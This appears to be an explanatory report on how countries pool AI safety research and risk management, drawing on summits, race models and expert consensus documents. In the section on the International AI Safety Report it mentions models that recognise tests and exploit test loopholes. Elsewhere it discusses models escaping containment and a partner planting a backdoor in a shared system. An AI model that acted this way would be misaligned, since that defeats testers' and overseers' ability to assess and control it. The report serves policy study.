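# Joint AI safety research and shared risk management between countries

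## What pooling AI research and risk means

Joint AI safety research is technical work that several countries do together to find, measure and reduce the harm AI systems can cause. Shared risk management is broader. Countries use common arrangements, such as an agreed test or a promise to warn each other, to identify, assess, reduce and respond to AI risks. Both mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

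Governments met to discuss AI safety in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, at a summit that the UK government called the first of its kind in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023. They were worried about people deliberately misusing the most capable models and about models that do not do what people intend. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

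### Where companies build AI and where people use it

American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI index. Private investment was much less even, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. In March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese competition. An arrangement that left out either country would therefore exclude some of the most advanced AI development.

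AI use is spread much more widely. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of that year, up from 16.3% the quarter before. The share was above 30% in 26 economies. It was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st.

Microsoft estimates these figures from anonymized data on its own products, adjusted for market share, internet access and population, as it explains in the full report, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The measure also counts any generative AI product, whatever its country of origin. Still, nearly half of working-age Norwegians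 use generative AI, and most of them probably rely on models that foreign companies trained under foreign law.

### The argument

The case for pooling has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some serious AI risks cross borders.
2. No country can manage those risks alone.
3. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is useful to every country, whichever one produced it.
4. Therefore countries should pool AI safety research and the handling of AI risks.

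Governments have already signed declarations that make much of this argument. The Bletchley Declaration states the first premise and something close to the conclusion in one sentence, saying that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and so are best addressed through international cooperation. A declaration of 9 November 2026 makes the second premise explicit by saying that no state, company or international organization "can solely manage all these risks". The French presidency titled it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

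A country can manage a good deal of AI risk at home, for instance by banning a product or keeping an unreliable system out of its hospitals. It is easy to accept that it cannot manage all AI risk alone. The claim that it needs partners for a particular danger is stronger and requires separate evidence for each danger.

The third premise treats safety knowledge as a public good, which benefits everyone, including those who did not fund it. Suppose researchers in one country find a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that a country could share such a technique if it lowers the risk for the whole world and gives away no commercial or military secrets. The second condition does not always hold, because some safety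 research also makes AI systems more powerful, an effect known as capability spillover, and a government may not want a rival to have that part of the research.

So a reader can accept all three premises without accepting the conclusion, which also requires that countries gain more from pooling than they give up. The argument as usually stated leaves out that step.

Much of the political dispute is about that missing step. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the argument doesn't require global regulation. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the week before that the two sides would work on ways to warn each other of safety problems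 and to share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

The State Department has even used the language of the second premise. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, it declared that "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone", as Anews reported in *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. But the statement was about supply chains, and the partners were nine countries in an American-led initiative. Washington accepts that it needs other countries for chips, ports and energy, but it has been more guarded about needing China to keep AI safe.

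Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument. Incidents are the most direct test of whether AI harm crosses borders and whether the affected country could have dealt with it alone. The theory of shared risks explains why countries acting separately might do too little about them. Expert judgement and joint tests of models bear on the third premise because they indicate which safety knowledge is useful abroad and which is too sensitive to share. Publication and funding records show how much research countries already do together, and so how much more there is to gain. Earlier joint projects and the proposals for a joint laboratory test the conclusion, by showing whether countries that accept the premises can make pooling work on terms they will accept.

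### Coordination and collaboration

Writers use the terms for joint work loosely, and Bucknall and colleagues found little academic agreement on their meanings. This report uses the definitions from their paper. **Coordination** means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel. **Collaboration** means that they pursue common goals jointly. **Cooperation** covers both.

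Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU reaffirmed that they meant to guide AI toward good uses but took on no joint task. Their example of collaboration is the American and British AI safety institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. A statement with many signatories is usually a sign of coordination, and it is not evidence that they have done any work together.

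### Evaluations, institutes and the steps of risk management

The o1 exercise was an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task, often a dangerous one, with a model's help than without it.

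An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Singapore all set one up in the months after Bletchley, and the EU gave its new AI Office a safety unit, as Courtney Lang wrote for the Atlantic Council in 2024. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link these bodies in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Lang noted that specialists did not agree on what counts as red-teaming, or on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one, so two institutes could test the same model and get results that could not be compared.

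Evaluation is only one part of managing a risk. For example, a model might help criminals break into computer networks. Somebody first has to *identify* this risk by noticing that models have begun to write working attack code. Testers then *assess* how good the code is and how much skill the user still needs. The developer can *reduce* the risk by training the model to refuse such requests, restricting access to it, or not releasing it. If an attack happens anyway, the people who discover it *respond* by warning other likely targets, and the developer repairs the model or shuts it down.

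Countries can share any of these steps without sharing the rest. In the Bletchley Declaration, participating countries agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks but to build "respective risk-based policies". In practice, this means they identify and assess risks together, and each government decides how to respond.

### Six degrees of pooling

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperation on AI safety can hurt a country that takes part.

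- The work may make AI more powerful everywhere. They mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and has improved performance along with safety.
- It may help a rival to catch up.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. A study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
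- A partner may abuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor (a concealed way in) in a system that the partners share.

How heavily these weigh depends on how much the partners do in common. The possible arrangements run, roughly, from light to heavy.

Shared assessments are the least demanding form of pooling. Scientists review the available evidence and write one report on it. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the United Nations. A government that takes part gives up some of its experts' time and its sole say over how to interpret the evidence. Bucknall and colleagues see some danger that governments will pressure the scientists who write such reports.

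A country starts to give up information when it shares tests. Good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and their methods can be valuable in themselves. For example, the simple prompt "think step by step" markedly improved language models' results on many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants to build that ability track their progress. A full joint exercise may require giving foreign staff access to the testing systems and the model itself. Tests for false or biased content are much less sensitive than tests for help with weapons.

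Pooling money means creating a common fund for safety research. Each contributing country gives up control over part of its research budget and pays for results that others can use for free. If some of those results turn out to make models more powerful, the country has also paid to strengthen its competitors.

Shared incident reporting costs little money, but it requires partners to disclose embarrassing failures. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so the most useful additions would be reports of failures that never reached the press. These are the failures that companies and security agencies have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Partners must also agree on what counts as an incident and who must be told about it. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel of this kind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but VOA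 noted that it was not yet operational in mid-November.

In a shared laboratory, the partners put staff and computing power under joint control. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a modest version, an international computing cluster for safety research. More ambitious versions are often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. Each country gives up exclusive control over expensive equipment, and the same chips that run safety experiments can also train a harmful system. But a country will find it harder to gain a secret advantage on a machine that all the partners use.

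Joint development of frontier AI would go furthest, because the partners would build the most capable models together instead of only studying them. A leading country would give up its lead, so the United States would have more to lose than Norway, which has no comparable lead. Each partner would presumably want a say in when to release the model or switch it off, and access to its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. All four of the risks above would apply in full.

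Countries can take these steps in a different order or skip some. Some governments would rather pay into a fund than disclose a near miss. The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common evaluation framework, a public repository that could hold testing methods and results, and closer sharing of information on serious incidents, but they did not promise a common budget.

### The summits

- **November 2023, Bletchley Park:** 28 countries and the EU agree to the Bletchley Declaration and resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.
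- **May 2024, Seoul:** sixteen developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include red-teaming and protection of model weights, as ITU records in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).
- **February 2025, Paris:** the emphasis moves from security and risk to the economy and society, in the description that Diplo gives in *AI Summit in Geneva*.
- **February 2026, New Delhi:** the summit leads to the New Delhi Declaration, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the choice of Geneva for the next meeting.
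- **November 2026, by video link:** outside the regular series, nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Call.

The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

Attendance at the summits has grown, but safety has had a smaller place in the program since Seoul. People who work on AI safety went to Paris in 2025 expecting the hosts to respect what Bletchley had begun, but "they were wrong", one of them wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The series is also weakly organized. Each host still sets the agenda and the secretariat is ad hoc, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for separate technical meetings so that work on frontier AI does not get lost in a larger event.

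The Paris Call of November 2026 made safety central again, but with fewer countries. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed, as did Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent joined the call, as Arab48 reported in *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. The complaint looks fair on incident sharing, where the signatories undertook only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

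## The theory of shared risks and shared research

If safety research is a public good, each government has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it. Economic theory therefore predicts roughly what happened with the Paris Call, whose signatories promised no common budget.

### Why countries pay too little

Suppose three countries can buy safety research. A unit costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each of them, whoever pays for it. A country that bought a unit alone would lose 0.5, so none of them does. But each unit is worth 1.5 to the three together, so if they bought it jointly they would gain 0.5 per unit, or about 0.17 each if they split the cost equally.

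Such a deal is hard to hold together. A country that drops out while the other two keep paying gets the full 0.5 for nothing, which is more than the 0.17 it gains by staying in. In a group of three, dropping out might not work, because the remaining two would be paying 1 for benefits worth exactly 1 to them and could well stop. In a group of ten, any nine would still gain 3.5 on each unit, so every member can be fairly confident that the others would carry on without it.

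Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed. Within a country, the government can solve the problem by taxing everybody, but no government stands above states. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies international agreements, writes that in a game played only once "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". The outlook is less bleak in practice because countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a partner that stops contributing.

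The example also treats the countries as equals. If a unit were worth 1.2 to the United States, Washington would buy it alone. But it would stop once the next unit was worth less than 1 to Americans, even if that unit was worth far more than 1 to the world. Governments also get benefits from safety research that they don't have to share, such as trained staff and early knowledge of what foreign models can do. So the theory predicts too little research rather than none.

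*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, lists free riding among the obstacles to safety measures that would benefit everyone. It adds that cooperation has to last for years or decades, while governments change much faster. Its example is Trump's decision to rescind a 2023 order that made developers of powerful models share safety details with the government. Such changes make free riding worse, because a country that expects its partner to withdraw after the next election has less reason to contribute now.

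Safety research is a public good only if it is published. A government that classifies its results keeps the benefit for itself. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the concept helps with advanced AI, and looks for answers in climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

### Total, best and weakest effort

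In the three-country example, contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not work like this. Sometimes everyone gets the amount that the largest single contributor provides, and sometimes only the amount that the smallest provides. He illustrates the second case with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on his own land. The sea floods the whole island through the weakest dike.

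Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies these distinctions to global problems. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best effort, because one country with a working missile system can protect everyone. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest effort, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. Barrett also discusses two problems that are more about how states behave than what they supply. One is mutual restraint, where states agree on what they will not do. The other is common standards, such as international time. Once most countries keep the same time, a country that differs mainly hurts itself, so nobody has to enforce the standard.

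AI safety tasks fall under all three headings.

| Task | What decides the result | What pooling can add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing many models in many languages; collecting incident reports | Total effort | More countries doing a share of the work |
| Discovering a method that keeps a powerful model under human control | Best effort | Enough money for one or more excellent teams, and a promise to publish |
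| Preventing dangerous models from escaping or being stolen | Weakest effort | Help for the least careful developer |
| Putting known safety methods into use | Mostly weakest effort | Training, money and inspection where practice is poor |

A single piece of work can move from one row to another. Discovering a safety method takes one good team, but the method protects people everywhere only if every relevant developer uses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an expert statement, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if they had been applied.

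Countries are also more tempted to free ride on some of these tasks than on others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports experiments in which people contributed one after another under each rule. Participants free rode least when the weakest effort counted and most when the best effort counted. This makes sense because if I build a low dike, I flood my own house and no neighbor can make up for it, while my missile adds nothing if my neighbor can already deflect the asteroid.

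An advantage of best-effort goods is that a single rich country may find them worth the whole price. But a review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that they still tend to be undersupplied when countries do not coordinate, because each country that could pay would rather another did. For AI, this suggests that two or three wealthy governments could fund a discovery for everyone, but will probably delay while they wait for each other to pay.

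### Containing dangerous models

Take four developers who each have to keep a dangerous model from escaping, and let one escape be enough to harm everyone. Three of them succeed with a chance of 0.99 and the fourth with a chance of 0.80. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all four succeed is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.776.

Suppose there is money to improve only one developer. Raising the weakest from 0.80 to 0.99 lifts the group's chance to 0.961, while making one of the strong developers perfect lifts it only to 0.784. Even if all three strong developers became perfect, the group's chance would be only 0.80. An agreement among careful countries that leaves out the least careful developer therefore can't raise the group's chance above that developer's own, however good the members' research is.

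This is slightly milder than Hirshleifer's pure weakest-effort rule, under which improving a strong developer would achieve nothing. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls such in-between cases weaker-link goods, and lists the control of computer viruses and infectious diseases among its examples. The arithmetic also assumes that an escape from any of the four does the same harm. If the careless developer has a much less capable model, the strongest developers deserve more of the attention than they would under this assumption.

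The example gives the clearest support for sharing safety knowledge with a rival, because a leading developer that hands over its containment methods protects its own country as well as the recipient's. That benefit could even justify paying the weaker party to adopt them. In practice, though, the sender often can't tell whether the recipient uses the methods or uses the time and money it saved to build a more powerful model.

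### When separate teams do better

Sharing research can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. Suppose two teams are looking for a way to detect deception in AI systems, and each has a 30% chance of success. If they use independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If they make identical attempts, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is still 30%. Merging two independent teams into one joint laboratory therefore improves the odds only if the merged team has a better than 51% chance of success. It might, if the problem needs equipment that neither team could afford alone.

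This is mainly an argument against a single research program. Two teams can share all their findings and still try different methods. Their methods will probably differ more if they talk, because otherwise one team can accidentally repeat the other's work. Coordination may therefore suit early research better than full collaboration.

Using the same containment method everywhere can make an escape less likely but more widespread. If four developers each have an independent 99% chance of containing their model, the chance of at least one escape is 3.9%. If all four rely on one shared method that works or fails everywhere at once, that chance falls to 1%, but all four models then escape together. The average number of escapes is the same in both cases. Which case is worse depends on whether the world could cope with one escaped model but not with four.

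Safer methods can also encourage people to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose that each deployment of an AI system carries a 10% risk of a disaster, and a new method cuts it to 5%. If a government that was willing to deploy once now deploys three times, the total risk becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 14.3%. Two deployments would carry a 9.75% risk, so the government has to slightly more than double its deployments before the total risk rises. Three deployments may also bring three times the benefit, so the government might accept the extra risk, even though its neighbors share that risk and may get none of the benefit.

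A more radical objection, from *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), is that a safety measure could postpone the first serious AI failure until systems are more powerful and the failure does more damage. If a rock climber is certain to fall at some point, chalk that helps her climb higher also makes her fall from a greater height. The conclusion follows if failure is certain, if safety measures only delay it, and if later failures are worse. The first two assumptions are hard to accept in general. Safety research might prevent failure altogether, and people can also use the extra time to learn how to survive one. Still, the argument is a fair warning about quick fixes that hide a problem until a model is in wide use.

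### Racing to the precipice

Models of technology races predict how rivals will behave when the winner gets a prize and a careless winner harms everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model for AI.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

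Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, we can consider what happens if one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ.
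- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The two balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. When μ is small, cutting corners can outweigh skill, and as μ approaches zero the teams take no precautions at all.

The researchers also solve versions in which each team knows only its own capability, and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

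| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, having fewer teams and less enmity between them generally makes the race safer, which favors pooling research. They suggest merging teams, and they name shared discoveries and joint projects as ways to build trust. Adding teams can make the race safer, though, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a team with low capability is then less likely to win. Information can also increase the danger: two moderately hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities are perfectly safe in the model, but they become dangerous once they learn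 how capable they are.

The model therefore supports joint projects but gives a reason for caution about joint testing, which shows rivals how capable each other's AI systems are. The strength of this concern depends on how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) vary in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Overall, public information is less risky in the model than private information, unless a small lead is nearly enough to decide the race.

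*Racing to the Precipice* does not model safety research. Its teams can be more careful only by moving more slowly. Studying what happens when a team discovers and shares a way to be careful with less loss of speed requires a different model.

### Safety not guaranteed

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states competing over a dangerous technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. It can wait, or it can deploy a version of the technology up to its own level. Below level 3, deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning but the highest risk of disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs no risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by e, which is less than 1, so both states would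 rather lose than have a disaster.

In one worked case, e is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries a 21% risk each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back while one is ahead and use only the weaker version if they draw level. If researchers cut that risk to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage because the risk is now worth taking, and the overall risk rises. Between about 17% and 20%, their behavior falls between these two cases, and the state that is behind still holds back. If researchers cut the risk much further, the overall risk falls again because the states are already deploying as much as they can.

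For a government deciding whether to share a safety result with a rival, two things therefore matter.

- A big improvement is safer to share than a small one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose that one instead.
- Sharing is more likely to help when enmity is high. Bitter rivals will deploy their most dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer reduces the risk. More moderate rivals may be holding back only because it is dangerous.

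The second point goes against the usual instinct to share with friends and keep secrets from enemies. Even so, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in this model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also considers the effect of the weaker side catching up, which could happen through capability spillover from a shared method. If enmity is high and the weaker side has a real chance of winning, catching up makes it more careful, because it gambles when it is behind. If enmity is moderate or the weaker side is far behind, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because that side would otherwise stay out. A leader that wants to help a rival therefore needs to know how desperate the rival is, which the rival has strong reason to hide.

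Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model, built by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two other researchers, in which competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough that everyone shares. A net increase in risk requires such restrictive assumptions that the guide calls it "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Seatbelts and bicycle helmets show the more usual pattern of risk compensation, in which people take somewhat more risk but still end up safer. Modeling Cooperation adds that safety improvements always reduce the risk when companies already build systems as powerful as they can. This is the situation in a race with little caution. On this evidence, risk compensation is a better argument for adding limits on deployment than for keeping safety methods secret.

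*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which a leading state shares ordinary AI discoveries with a weaker state, which in return gives up trying to build a transformative system first. The two states avoid funding the same discovery twice, and the weaker one avoids repeating the leader's accidents. Cash would work less well because the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the weaker state, expecting this, would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the weaker state close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

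The bargain can still fail if the gap between the two states is too small or too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. When it is one ahead, the weaker state prefers to race, and when it is three ahead, the leader chooses not to share.

### Formal work since 2025

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two AI companies would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced company stays below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The companies race if that risk is low and pace themselves so that safety can keep up if it is high. In the middle range, either outcome is possible,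 and which one occurs can depend on what each company expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Their findings help explain how shared safety research could encourage either racing or restraint. Lowering the danger at a given level of capability makes racing more attractive, much as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. But a faster rise in the safety threshold favors pacing, presumably because a company that pauses has a shorter wait. A joint program that steadily produces safety results could therefore encourage restraint, while a single modest fix could undermine it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies possibly can, however, racing can remain an equilibrium.

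Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information is a "curse" because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so a team that learns it is in a close race can respond only by choosing less safety. When rivals can watch each other and respond, information also lets them punish cheating. Governments that meet every year are closer to this second situation, so the case for joint testing is stronger than the older model implies.

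*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the risk of catastrophe when three companies race through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the common rule that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Requiring them all to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, with no limit on speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%.

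In Gan's model, safety research and slowing down depend on each other, even though that comparison makes research look like a poor substitute for delay. A year of safety work at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay is valuable because researchers use the time to learn, and without that learning a slower company would only spend more months exposed to a dangerous system.

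Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its capability findings at once. No company could get ahead, each would bear all the danger that its own research added, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This is an argument for the most ambitious kind of pooling, in which rivals share the knowledge that governments most want to protect. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals also read what they publish. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

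*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. The paper is not about international relations, but most countries have many specialists and no frontier developer. Their governments can regulate only the specialists unless they work with the countries where the developers are.

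### What the models leave out

None of these models can be used to estimate how likely a disaster is. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says his numbers are not estimates. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, he finds no strength of competition that reproduces the race he assumes. Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several, so real rivals who misjudge each other could face more danger than the reported figures suggest.

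The players are also much simpler than countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, has two identical players and acknowledges that other states and private companies may be involved. It also treats the speed of safety learning as fixed from outside the model, as Fudenberg and Koh do. This is a serious gap for the question of pooling research. Countries do not choose between joint and separate safety research in any of the models above, so the benefit of joint work is an assumption.

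Players in these models generally agree on how dangerous the technology is, but governments disagree about it. A leader who believes the risk is small will behave like a player in a low-risk race, even if the true risk is high and every other leader knows it. Shared scientific assessments might therefore change behavior more than shared safety techniques would, though a model in which all players hold the same beliefs cannot test this.

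Finally, identifying which research a rival could turn into a more powerful system takes people who know the field. A formula can't do that, and it can't make a promise binding. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found that papers on AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, but disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make their cooperation credible and enforce it.

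## Expert judgement on what countries can share

A government that wants to know whether a piece of safety research would help a rival has to ask people who understand the research. Large international groups of experts have addressed this question in joint documents on AI risks and research priorities, and a smaller group has rated several kinds of safety work by how risky each would be for rivals to do together.

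### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. An interim report came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The UK government commissioned the latest edition, according to IISD, an institute that follows international negotiations. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run it.

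Governments nominated experts to advise on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) but did not write it. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy economies) nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel. A team of more than 30 people wrote the report under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, who has final responsibility for it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The panel then commented on the combined draft, along with reviewers from companies and civil society and a group of senior researchers. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no government's nominee could veto any of the text.

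Bengio and colleagues do not describe a vote on their report or a procedure for attaching a dissent to it. They state that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported the work. They do describe disputes among researchers. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset those AI eliminates, while others expect employment and wages to fall. Readers can therefore see where researchers disagree, but not whether the Chinese and British nominees disagreed with each other. This makes the report better evidence of what scientists know than of what governments would accept.

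The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, including on whether governments should cooperate or what they should share, though two ministers call for cooperation in their forewords. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, promises to strengthen international partnerships and scientific collaboration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, calls international cooperation essential, but lists it alongside open models and fair access to computing power and data. A country without frontier developers may care more about access to AI than about exchanging safety methods.

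One of the report's findings is a problem for all these governments. It has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before a model is released. Any government that tests models would benefit from a solution, whoever found it.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and annual assessments in this field go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described new models that had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

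### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025 to agree on which AI safety problems researchers should work on. They produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which builds on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of Britain's AI safety institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds until it contained points of broad agreement.

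The 2025 edition sorts research into three areas.

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes designing tests that work even when a model recognizes them.
- **Development** covers methods that developers apply before they release a system, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.
- **Control** covers monitoring a system in use and stopping it when it does something wrong.

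A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area, because incidents had increased despite efforts to prevent them. Resilience measures include repairing software in critical infrastructure faster and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. One principle is that people must be able to interrupt the agents.

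The 2026 edition also argues for sharing. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash hurts confidence in flying generally. It argues that AI has similar "areas of mutual interest", including certain risk evaluations, risk-management standards and ways of verifying claims. Agreed risk thresholds are another example, since competing companies can both know which test result should stop a release without revealing how to build the model.

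Agreeing on this list is much easier than acting on it. A participant who endorses research on DNA screening has not promised any money, data or access to a model. The drafters were also looking for points that most people could accept, so a research problem that Chinese and American experts viewed very differently was unlikely to make the final text, though it might be the one a government most needs advice on.

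### Unofficial talks, a UN panel and a letter

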